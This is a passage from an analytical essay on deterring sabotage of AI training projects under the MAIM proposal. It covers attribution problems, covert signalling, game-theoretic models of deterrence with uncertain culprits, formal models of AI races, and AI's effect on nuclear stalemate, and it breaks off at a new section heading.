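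Wildeford and Delaney argue that attacks would be hard to attribute, but also that the United States could try to deter them by committing in advance to massive retaliation. The harder attribution is, the less that commitment would deter a saboteur. Both points can hold if they apply to different attacks. Retaliation may well deter a missile strike on a data centre, because its origin would be obvious, but do little to deter a hidden cyberattack.

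Anonymity makes sabotage less risky for the attacker and harder for others to restrain. Under MAIM, states are supposed to sabotage only projects that threaten their survival. A state that expected to escape blame could also attack an ordinary commercial model to help its own companies, and nobody could hold it to the agreed limits.

This weakens even the threat to disable. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) sets out the usual requirements for coercion, which go back to Schelling. The target must know that it is being harmed because of something it is doing, and that the harm will end if it stops. An unnamed saboteur cannot easily assure the target that the harm will end. In the earlier race example, sabotage that wiped out the project deterred the government if it succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time. If the government expects anonymous attacks on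 its modest projects too, and so values restraint at 20 instead of 40, sabotage must succeed more than 70 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing its source, but the developer also has to believe that holding back would make it stop.

### What a hidden attack can communicate

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see hidden attacks as a way to slow a rival while limiting the diplomatic fallout. Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to express a state's "rising discomfort" with what its rival is doing. A single attack can do both only if the right people recognize it as sabotage. If the engineers blame a bug, the project loses a few weeks and their government learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. It may even wrongly conclude that they will tolerate the project, because as far as it can tell, it crossed the red line and nobody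 responded.

A covert attack that does visible damage can carry some warning even if its sponsor stays hidden. In *The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare*, Libicki (2012) uses "non-obvious warfare" for operations that leave the victim unsure who attacked, or whether anyone did. He thinks such operations are no use for specific threats, because a state that says "don't tread on me" has to reveal who "me" is, but that they can convey the more general message that "if you do this then bad things will happen to you". The warning works better if several states share the grievance. Libicki's example is Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, which all oppose China's conduct in the South China Sea.

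Libicki adds that anonymous pressure is better at discouraging an act than at compelling one, because separate parties agree more easily on what to condemn than on what the target should do instead. MAIM requires both kinds of pressure. China, Russia and some American allies might all want to stop an American company from handing its research over to AI, but if they demand inspections of the company's data centres, somebody has to say whose inspectors will come.

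A government might learn from experience what is prohibited. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Joseph (2025) in which any of several states could be behind each attack, and the target gradually notices that certain conduct is always followed by an attack. But this takes repetition, and Libicki doubts that a sustained campaign can stay hidden. If investigators have an independent one-in-ten chance of tracing each attack, they have about a 65 per cent chance of tracing at least one of ten. Very large training runs are also expensive and infrequent, so a government may see only two or three failures, each of which could have other causes.

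A state could instead tell its rival privately what it had done and why. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, challenge the common view that secret action cannot send a credible signal, and cite President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an attempt to convey intentions and coerce an adversary. O'Rourke (2017), reviewing their article, explains that such signals can show resolve to local allies as well as to adversaries. Nixon was hiding the bombing from Americans, and the forces being bombed certainly knew about it. A state that privately admitted sabotage would likewise keep it secret from the public, but it could no longer deny the act to the victim, who could also repair the weakness it had exploited.

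### Whether an attack without a demand reveals its author

Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that strategists exaggerate the attribution problem. Coercion means harming someone to change their behaviour, so the attacker has to reveal what change it wants. The demand may identify the attacker if only one state would benefit. If several would, the victim can retaliate against something they all value. In Blagden's example, a NATO member launches an anonymous cyberattack on Russia. Russia could threaten an interest that all NATO members share without knowing which one was responsible.

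But sabotage need not come with a demand. Libicki notes that delaying Iran's nuclear programme benefited Israel whether or not anyone knew who had done it. Blagden accepts that Stuxnet was meant to wear down Iran's nuclear capability and made no explicit demand, but argues that its sponsors' interests were easy to work out once it was discovered. He says an attacker can erase its identity but can only obscure its interests, because it has to advance them somehow.

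If an AI project were sabotaged, almost everyone would have a motive. Rival great powers and competing companies want a dominant project to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned about fully automated AI research, because they would suffer too if its makers lost control. These suspects may share only a wish to see the project delayed, so the obvious way to punish them is to speed it up. Iran threatened something similar after a suspicious blackout at its Natanz nuclear facility in 2021. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, blamed Israel and said Iran could now fill the site with centrifuges of several times the capacity. An AI developer that responded in the same way would intensify the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

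Blagden also suggests how an innocent state could clear itself. If it gives up whatever it stood to gain from the attack, it credibly signals that it was not responsible, and the victim can turn to the next most likely suspect. This might work after an attack that seemed to support a territorial claim, since the suspect could drop the claim. But China would gain time from a spoiled American training run, and it could give that time back only by pausing its own AI work. Few innocent governments would do so, so a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt.

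The victim could also punish every suspect. Blagden thinks Iran did roughly this after Stuxnet, acting against Israel through Hezbollah and Hamas and launching cyberattacks on the United States and Saudi Arabia in 2012. He concedes that punishing the innocent is unjust and can create new enemies, but thinks a powerful state might accept this if the stakes were high enough. This policy would be reckless among nuclear powers, because if the United States punished both China and Russia for an act that only one had committed, it would be attacking a nuclear power that had done nothing to it.

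Blagden's argument is strongest when the attacker wants something from the victim. He accepts that spying is different while it stays secret: "Something reliant on going undiscovered cannot be used as a coercive lever." A thief may still reveal itself by using stolen secrets, as when China built data about the American F-35 fighter into its own aircraft and radar. A saboteur who only wants a rival's project to fail doesn't need to use stolen secrets and so avoids this risk of exposure.

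### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Doubt about who did it can also suit the victim. Libicki points out that it gives a government an excuse not to respond and helps it resist popular calls for war. The political scientist Austin Carson has studied cases in which governments kept quiet even though they knew who was responsible. Soviet pilots secretly fought the Americans during the Korean War, and according to a review in Lawfare, the United States detected them and kept the secret for about half a century.

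In an interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson attributes this collusion to both adversaries' fear of unwanted escalation. War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* lists two of the pressures that worried leaders, hawks at home and misunderstandings about whether the other side wanted to keep the war limited. Secrecy from the public relieved some of that pressure. The drawback is that open intervention is often more likely to succeed, as Stacie Goddard notes in her introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020).

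The cases in Carson's *Secret Wars* suggest how sabotage could be secret and still serve as a warning. American officials who found Chinese code in a training cluster could understand the warning, say nothing in public, and slow the project down without appearing to give in. This would work only if they found the code. Carson reports that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, but foreign pilots in combat are much easier to notice than a few altered lines in a large body of software. The secret would also be harder to keep because a private company would share it, and the company's investors and customers would want to know why its new model was late.

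Libicki is more pessimistic about where such an exchange could lead. The victim might retaliate in secret, and both sides might keep the damage limited to avoid an open war. Their secret services would have a reason to protect each other, because exposure could shift influence to commanders who fight openly. But each side might also decide that it could do anything as long as it stayed hidden. If a much more destructive exchange then became public, both sides would make their next threats from that higher level of destruction. The superpowers avoided this in Korea, but leaders who believed a rival's AI project threatened their survival might not show the same restraint.

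### Sabotage that makes a state doubt itself

Clandestine sabotage can influence a government that never discovers it. Vićić and colleagues model a state deciding whether to continue a programme under threat of sanctions. The state does not know the programme's true chance of success and relies on an estimate, which hidden sabotage can lower.

Suppose success is worth 100 and the sanctions would cost 55, so the state should continue only if it thinks the chance of success is above 55 per cent. The true chance is 60 per cent, but sabotage halves the reading to 30. The state thinks it equally likely that its rival did or did not interfere. In the model, it then averages the reading it sees and the reading it would have seen without sabotage:

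0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 per cent.

It gives up a programme that was worth continuing. If it had been 90 per cent sure of interference, its estimate would have been 57 per cent and it would have carried on.

The formula probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that a bad reading does not make the state more suspicious. If the state had initially considered every chance of success equally likely and then treated the bad reading as evidence of sabotage, it would have arrived at 50 per cent instead of 45, but in this example it would still have given up.

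In this model, the demand is made through the public threat of sanctions, and the sabotage sends no message. Sabotage works only while the victim does not expect it, and its benefit shrinks towards nothing as the victim becomes surer of the rival's abilities. But if the rival then stops, a victim that is 90 per cent sure of sabotage and sees a true reading of 30 per cent will still put its chances of success at 57 per cent, and continue with a programme it should have dropped. The rival may therefore have to keep attacking just to prevent this overconfidence.

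Vićić and colleagues see this pattern in Iran, which fired nuclear scientists before Stuxnet came to light but later became quick to suspect sabotage. After a fire at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel, and the Israeli defence minister, Benny Gantz, replied, "Not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us." In North Korea, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage after a series of missile failures. He also publicly honoured the missile scientists, and the programme continued. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Experts disagree about whether the United States sabotaged the North Korean missiles, and Vićić and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether Iran would have negotiated without Stuxnet.

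Disguising sabotage as engineering error conflicts with MAIM. A government that publishes its red lines and describes how it would enforce them gives its rival a reason to suspect sabotage whenever a training run goes badly. Publicity makes the threat more credible, but it also makes it harder to convince the rival that its own engineers are at fault. The rival would also suspect sabotage when the cause was a genuine bug. Libicki warned that once states disguise attacks as accidents, "many accidents will start to smell like attacks".

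### Three suspects and one failed training run

Suppose an American company's largest training run produces a model far worse than its engineers predicted. Three states have the skill and a motive to sabotage it: China, which is the nearest competitor; Russia, which is too far behind to compete; and an American ally, which fears that the company will lose control of its AI. In fact Russia did it, by altering a few lines of the code that feeds data to the model, and made no demand.

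At first the company sees only a disappointing model. Its security staff might put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent, of Chinese sabotage at 30, of Russian sabotage at 15 and of sabotage by the ally at 5. If the engineers conclude it was an accident, they will start again. Russia will have gained a few months but deterred nobody, because nobody in Washington will have heard of an attack.

Then an engineer finds the altered lines. If they rule out an accident and reveal nothing else, the probability for each suspect doubles, to 60 per cent for China, 30 for Russia and 10 for the ally. Blagden's method does not separate the suspects, because all three wanted a delay. Libicki recommends looking at means, motive and opportunity, which can be enough to identify a culprit even without physical evidence. He notes that if a nuclear bomb hidden in a suitcase had gone off in the United States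 in 1962, only three other countries would have had the means and only the Soviet Union a motive. But here all three suspects have the means and a motive. An official who blames China, the most likely culprit, has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

Only Russia's leaders know the truth, and they have good reason to keep quiet. China's leaders know that China is innocent, if they know everything their own hackers have done. To prove it, they might have to show American investigators the records of China's cyber operations, which hardly any government would do. They may see the accusation as an honest mistake, the result of a frame-up, or a pretext for attacking China's own AI projects. The ally knows only that it was not responsible. It may conclude that China has begun to enforce a limit on AI, and that it can leave enforcement to China.

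China would be in a worse position if it had followed the MAIM proposal. Suppose Beijing had announced that it would sabotage any American project that fully automated AI research, and the run had failed just after the company reached that point. American officials might then be 90 per cent sure that China was responsible. A third party can use a public red line to time an attack so that the state that drew the line is blamed. This could lead to a catalytic war, which is a war between two states triggered by a third party.

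Blagden considers a similar plot, in which Russia stages a cyberattack on American forces in Asia and makes China look responsible. He thinks this would be risky for Russia, because the two victims could compare evidence and retaliate together, provided neither feared that the other would strike while they talked. Sabotage of a training run should leave more time for such talks than an attack on military forces would. If Washington nevertheless blamed China and disabled a Chinese data centre, Beijing would see this as an unprovoked attack on its AI industry, and might well conclude that the United States was seeking dominance itself.

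## Formal models of deterrence with an uncertain culprit

For a secret attack, the chance of retaliation in the earlier inequality is the product of two other chances, and the threat of punishment deters when

d × a × C > G

where d is the chance that the victim detects the attack, a is the chance that it then blames the right state, C is the penalty, and G is what the attacker expects to gain. With d at 0.5, a at 0.4 and C at 40, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, which does not deter an attack worth 10. If a rose to 0.6, the expected penalty would be 12, which does.

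This rule does not account for the punishment of innocent states. Suppose a state that does nothing still has a 10 per cent chance of suffering retaliation, because the victim sometimes mistakes an accident for an attack and blames that state. If attacking raises the chance to 20 per cent, the attack adds only ten percentage points of risk, and the expected penalty that deters it is 4 instead of 8. Wrongful retaliation therefore weakens deterrence by reducing what a state gains from not attacking.

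The rule also treats *a* as a fixed property of the victim's technology, but in Baliga and colleagues' game it depends partly on how the other potential attackers behave.

### A game with several suspects

The game has one defender and any number of potential attackers. Chance either gives one attacker an opportunity, which it may or may not take, or gives nobody an opportunity. The defender sees only a signal of what happened, which represents all its evidence, such as which systems failed, where the traffic came from and how the code was written. One possible signal means "business as usual". The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

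An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. An attacker whose x is 0.3 will therefore attack only if doing so raises its chance of suffering retaliation by less than 30 percentage points. The defender loses K if it is attacked and gains y by retaliating against the guilty party, perhaps because this interrupts the attack, discourages future ones or satisfies a wish for revenge. Retaliating against an innocent party brings it y − 1, which is always a loss. K is larger than y, so the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and avenge it. Each player knows its own x or y but only the likely range of everyone else's.

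If the defender believes with probability b that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worth

b × y + (1 − b) × (y − 1) = y − (1 − b)

so it retaliates when b is greater than 1 − y. A defender with a y of 0.3 has to be more than 70 per cent sure.

The defender can make three kinds of error. A false alarm means perceiving an attack when there was none, and a detection failure means missing a real one, as Iran did with Stuxnet. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In the earlier example of the failed training run, American officials might blame China for a software bug, never find the lines that Russia altered, or find them and punish China.

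### Why one attacker's aggression encourages the others

A small example shows how suspects affect one another. A and B are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. When an attack happens, the evidence points to the true attacker 80 per cent of the time and to the other suspect 20 per cent. The defender retaliates only when it is at least 70 per cent sure who attacked.

If each suspect takes its opportunities with probability 0.2, evidence against B makes B's guilt

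(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 80 per cent

likely, and the defender retaliates. Now let A's probability rise to 0.6 while B's stays the same. More of the evidence against B now comes from attacks by A, and B's guilt is only

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 57 per cent

likely. B escapes, although neither its behaviour nor the quality of the evidence has changed.

These attack rates were chosen for the example and are not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only its own choice, but here B could attack safely and so would attack more often. Once its attack rate passed 0.35, B would again be more than 70 per cent likely to be guilty when the evidence pointed to it, and retaliation would resume.

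Baliga and colleagues prove that the same effect occurs in their full game, where the attackers choose how often to attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others never attack less and generally attack more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that "even France can hack us" once Russia is the obvious suspect.

Despite this mutual encouragement, Baliga and colleagues' game always has exactly one equilibrium, because suspicion is relative. If A and B both double their attack rates, each is at least as suspect as before. In models of crime waves, mutual encouragement can often feed on itself, so that the same population could settle into either a peaceful pattern or a violent one, because each crime occupies police who might have caught another criminal.

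The proof assumes a second equilibrium with different attack rates. The attacker whose rate rose by the largest proportion would be more suspect whatever the evidence, so it would face more retaliation and should attack less. This contradicts the assumption that it attacks more.

This is mildly reassuring about AI sabotage. A rumour could not move the states in this game from restraint to constant attacks unless it changed their gains, their penalties or their beliefs about one another's motives. But diplomats also could not make the states more peaceful just by encouraging everyone to expect peace.

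The defender must also consider suspects that seem less hostile. If American officials assumed that China was behind every attack on an AI company, Russia could attack without risk. When the evidence is equally good against everyone, the more hostile attackers are more suspect, so they attack only for bigger gains. Attack rates therefore differ less than one would expect from the attackers' motives alone.

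### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

In its 2015 cyber strategy, the US Department of Defense called attribution "a fundamental part" of deterrence and described heavy investment in it. Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model, some improvements in attribution always help or at least never do harm.

| Change in the defender's information | Why it strengthens deterrence |
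|---|---|
| It detects more attacks, and always identifies who carried out the new ones | Attackers are less likely to go unnoticed, and no innocent party becomes more suspect |
| It has fewer false alarms | Each sign of an attack is more convincing |
| It detects more attacks of every kind and identifies attackers as accurately as before | Each sign of an attack is more convincing, just as with fewer false alarms |
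| It stops noticing attacks that it could not pin on the right attacker | Those attacks no longer confuse the evidence against others |

False alarms are especially relevant to AI because training runs can fail for many innocent reasons. Suppose a rival sabotages one in ten of a company's large runs, and the company's monitoring flags 60 per cent of the sabotaged runs and 20 per cent of the others. A flagged run is only 25 per cent likely to have been sabotaged. If better diagnostic tools cut the false alarm rate from 20 to 2 per cent, that likelihood rises to 77 per cent, which a government might act on. Tools that help engineers recognize an ordinary bug could do as much for deterrence as tools that trace an intruder.

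Better detection can backfire if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to attribute. In Baliga and colleagues' example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It misses a third of all attacks. Some of the evidence it finds can only come from a Saudi attack, while the rest usually comes from an Israeli attack but sometimes from a Saudi one. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. When the evidence points to Israel, the probability that Israel is guilty is 76 per cent, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

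Iran then improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. At the old attack rates, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be correct only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence in the evidence against Israel to 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating altogether and both rivals attack whenever they can. A monitoring system that found many more suspicious changes to a company's training code could have a similar effect if the additional changes carried fewer clues to their origin.

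A defender can also end up worse off by seeking more certainty. In another example, the United States retaliates against North Korea when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers and it is at least 50 per cent sure that the attack is real. North Korea attacks with probability 25 per cent, and at that rate suspicious traffic makes the United States exactly 50 per cent sure. American investigators then learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, which they can find in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they see suspicious traffic without the snippet, their confidence is now only 40 per cent, because a real attack might well have contained it. North Korea can therefore attack more often before such traffic triggers retaliation, and its attack rate rises to 33 per cent.

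Both results depend on the attackers knowing how good the defender's information is. A secret improvement in that information cannot embolden them, although Baliga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers would be completely unaware of one. Even if attacks become more frequent, the defender's retaliation also becomes more accurate, so the defender is worse off overall only if each attack does enough harm.

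### Whom a false flag imitates

In a further version of the game, one attacker can try to make its attacks look like someone else's. It prefers to imitate states that are aggressive and easy to copy, detect and identify. Being easy to detect and identify makes a state a better disguise because, if that state's own attacks nearly always leave evidence pointing to it, such evidence is very convincing and little suspicion falls on the imitator. Copying the same state every time would make the evidence less convincing, so the imitator may need to vary its disguise.

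This gives each government a reason to care about its own hackers' reputation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that China's reputation for cyberattacks tempts other attackers to pose as China, and that fear of such deception helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China.

The imitator in this game only wants to avoid punishment. A state trying to start a catalytic war would also gain from retaliation against the wrong party. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that people who want war between the United States and China "have every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it".

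### Deciding on the response in advance

So far the defender has chosen its response after the attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent it. A government can instead try to commit in advance through a published doctrine, a treaty or standing military orders. Baliga and colleagues show that with the best such commitment, every attacker attacks less often or equally often. The defender promises to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to after some kinds of evidence, and may promise to retaliate less after others.

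Another of their examples shows why. The defender may see strong evidence, middling evidence or nothing unusual. Strong evidence is three times as likely after an attack as without one, but middling evidence is equally likely either way. Without a commitment, the attacker attacks at every opportunity, so even middling evidence makes its guilt 50 per cent likely, and the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence. With a commitment, the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. This is just enough to deter the attacker when its gain from attacking is low. Ignoring middling evidence does not weaken deterrence, because that evidence is just as likely to appear when the attacker holds back.

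The same reasoning counts against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. The location of a server is often weak evidence, as it was for Karen's computer in Arkansas. A government that always acted on such evidence would punish more innocent parties, and the problem would get worse as deterrence improved, because a growing share of apparent attacks would be false alarms.

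In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky draw on this to advise the United States to commit itself to retaliating hard when attribution is clear and holding back when it is ambiguous. They also argue that it should concentrate its threats on the adversaries it can most easily deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. The easiest to deter are states whose attacks are easy to trace, or that would respond strongly to a slightly higher risk of retaliation, for instance because their own computers are vulnerable. Deterring them also makes attacks by other states easier to attribute, because there are fewer plausible suspects.

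This advice would be hard to follow after an attack on a leading AI company. A president who had promised restraint in ambiguous cases would face pressure to break the promise, particularly if officials thought they knew the culprit but could not reveal how they knew.

In the model, a new weapon never weakens deterrence if it is more destructive than any the defender already has, but a milder one can. A defender with weak evidence may choose the mild weapon when it would otherwise have used the severe one, and attackers take this into account. At face value, this suggests that a state might deter sabotage of its AI projects better if it had only severe responses available.

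However, the model is a poor guide to that decision because it assumes that the defender is willing to carry out its threats. It also leaves out the wider consequences of normalizing the use of some weapons, as Baliga and colleagues acknowledge for nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns against leaving the saboteur with only severe options. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation".

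### When a victim should assign blame

A victim that knows who attacked it may still prefer to say nothing. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model this choice with one attacker and one victim. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it through retaliation or political embarrassment. The victim may or may not be knowledgeable, meaning that it can attribute the attack convincingly and tell whether the attacker is vulnerable.

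A victim that knows who attacked it always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker is invulnerable, the victim blames it only when staying silent would hurt the victim more than making an accusation it cannot follow with punishment. Edwards and colleagues apply this to Syria, which did not blame Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction there. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it could not punish Israel, and an accusation without punishment would have made it look weak.

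A victim that lacks this knowledge has to act on v, its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains it g, blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, and silence costs it n. It should assign blame when v × g − (1 − v) × C is greater than −n, which is the case when

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

If C is 10, g is 6 and n is 2, the victim should assign blame when it thinks the attacker is more than 50 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n, the penalty for staying silent, from 2 to 6, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. A government under public pressure may therefore rationally make an accusation that it would have thought too risky a week earlier. A leading AI company could create this pressure by announcing that someone had sabotaged its new model.

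An invulnerable state always attacks because blame does not harm it. A vulnerable state that expects the victim to blame it attacks only if the gain exceeds the harm from blame. If the victim will assign blame only when it is knowledgeable, a vulnerable state has to estimate how likely the victim is to be knowledgeable. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 40, it holds back only if it puts that probability above 25 per cent.

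Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, and does better to reduce the attacker's gain or increase the harm the attacker suffers if blamed. The first claim seems too strong, because in the example just given, a victim that visibly improved its attribution could raise the attacker's estimate from 20 to 30 per cent and prevent the attack. They also argue that unequal attribution is dangerous, because a state that is poor at identifying attackers is likely to become a victim and may attack first because it has little to lose. Peace could therefore be more stable if both sides improved. This is a reason for AI rivals to share some forensic methods, though each would worry about teaching the other how to avoid them.

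A third party or an accident can also end peace between two states in this model. If a victim wrongly blames its rival and punishes it, the rival becomes a victim and faces the same decision. The two may then exchange attacks over something neither did.

### Formal models of AI rivalry

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage between the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the thinking people now do in economic and military work. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other.

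In an example with invented payoffs, each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage therefore gains a state one point whether its rival refrains (4 instead of 3) or also sabotages (1 instead of 0).

Root's basic game leads to actual sabotage, as in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, rather than to the restraint that fear of sabotage produces in MAIM. But the game is played only once, so neither state can reward the other's restraint. Repetition often makes cooperation easier by allowing such rewards, yet Root finds that it increases instability, as do powerful new weapons from AGI and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Root finds more room for cooperation after adding shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.

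Root's game has only two players, so each has only one possible foreign saboteur. Other recent models of the AI race leave out sabotage. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both tend to hurry when being first is worth more than the perceived downside of hurrying. They may still hurry when it is worth less, but cooperation becomes more stable.

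Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and find four possible situations, depending on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains:

- Both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
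- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- The leader pauses, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it and races.

A pause becomes easier to sustain as the expected catastrophe grows worse. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe can make no difference to deterrence if the catastrophe would hit everyone and the winner would take nearly everything. In a simplified calculation, winning is worth W, losing is worth L, and the expected damage from a catastrophe is D whichever state deploys AGI first. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway compares W − D with L − D. The D cancels, so the state hurries however large D is.

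The disagreement is about whether a state's own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. Fear of the catastrophe can support a pause if restraint would help, but it gives the state no reason to stop if its rival will go ahead regardless.

Sabotage could matter more than a shared catastrophe in this calculation because it would fall on the state that races. If racing brings an expected loss of S from sabotage and holding back does not, the state compares W − D − S with L − D, and restraint is the better choice when S is greater than W − L. This is a stronger formal case for MAIM than the general fear of superintelligence. But if saboteurs also attack restrained projects, S appears on both sides and cancels, as D does.

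### What the models leave out

Baliga and colleagues set aside domestic politics, reputation and the classic problem of whether a threat is credible. In their model, the defender always gains from punishing a state it knows is guilty. A president who identified Russia as the saboteur of a training run might gain nothing from punishing it if doing so risked a nuclear crisis. Edwards and colleagues include public anger and damage to reputation, but only as fixed costs. Neither model covers why the public becomes angry, how leaders inflame or calm that anger, or how one response changes what rivals expect the next time.

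Attackers and defenders are also separate players in Baliga and colleagues' game, whereas the United States and China could each sabotage the other's AI projects while defending their own. Baliga and colleagues suggest extending the game to cover this. A state might then punish the wrong rival, which might retaliate and spread the conflict. But if the wrongly punished state could not tell who had hit it, it might not respond, and the escalation would stop.

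These models show how easily anonymity could protect a saboteur, though they don't predict how likely an AI stalemate is. Suppose three rivals are equally likely to have sabotaged an American project and there is no further evidence. Each is 33 per cent likely to be guilty, so a defender that has to be 70 per cent sure will punish none of them. MAIM relies on rivals being able to sabotage dangerous projects, but the same anonymity also protects them when they sabotage harmless ones, which undermines MAIM. A full model of MAIM would need several possible saboteurs, uncertain evidence, and a way for the saboteurs to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones.

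A formal model would also need realistic numbers, most of which are unavailable. No outsider knows how much China's leaders would gain from delaying an American AI model, or how sure an American president would have to be before retaliating. The rate of false alarms is easier to estimate, because AI companies can count how often their training runs fail for ordinary reasons. But they have commercial reasons to keep those figures private, and publishing them would also help a saboteur judge how much damage could be mistaken for ordinary failures.

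## What AI does to the existing nuclear stalemate

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably won't end mutual assured destruction, a question they wrote about in Foreign Affairs in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they set out three ways it might. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the command networks that would order retaliation, or build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

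### How complete a first strike has to be

Take a country with 100 warheads and an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five warheads survive. The chance that none does is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance against each warhead, it rises to 37 per cent. An attacker that wanted to be 90 per cent sure of destroying them all would need about 99.9 per cent against each. The defender can also undo much of the attacker's progress by building more, since with 200 warheads the 37 per cent falls to 13.

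Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. In practice, a single submarine carries many warheads. If the 100 warheads were on five submarines, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, it would have a 77 per cent chance of destroying them all. This is one reason states spread their weapons among silos, trucks, submarines and aircraft, which have different weaknesses.

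The assumption would not hold at all if the whole command system failed, because every warhead needs a launch order. If a cyberattack had a 10 per cent chance of blocking all launch orders, the chance of no retaliation in the first example would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent, even if the attacker found no more warheads.

The attacker also has to worry that its estimates are wrong, because it cannot rehearse the attack. If there is an even chance that the defender's decoys have cut the true success rate against each target from 99 to 90 per cent, the chance of complete success is 18 per cent instead of 37.

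### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining many weak clues, such as faint sounds, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and slight wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation suggests also using satellites that send laser pulses into the water, and underwater drones to follow any submarine that is found.

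Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that no algorithm can fully overcome the noise of the ocean. A more sensitive search also produces more false alarms. If a search divides an ocean into 100,000 patches and wrongly flags one in a thousand, each sweep produces 100 false contacts, and the country hiding its submarines can add more by playing submarine recordings underwater. Stefanick also points out that the new sensors are easier to use near home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near their own coasts, where they can use sensors and drones to find the American submarines hunting them. The United States instead relies on having tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide its submarines in.

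Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, similarly considers a threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades. Sanchez examines the technologies most often mentioned as threats and finds that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) improves detection, and that it does so gradually.

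Others expect much faster change. An article published by City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Asia Times reports on Chinese articles claiming that an AI-assisted system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. But it cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, who point out that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

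The more cautious studies have better evidence, but there is some historical reason to doubt them. For parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It was never good enough for a disarming strike, even though it had 96 attack submarines in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Pimpale's drones are meant to fill that kind of gap. Winter-Levy also acknowledges that AI might invent an unanticipated method of detection, which no study of known technologies can rule out.

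### Tracking mobile launchers

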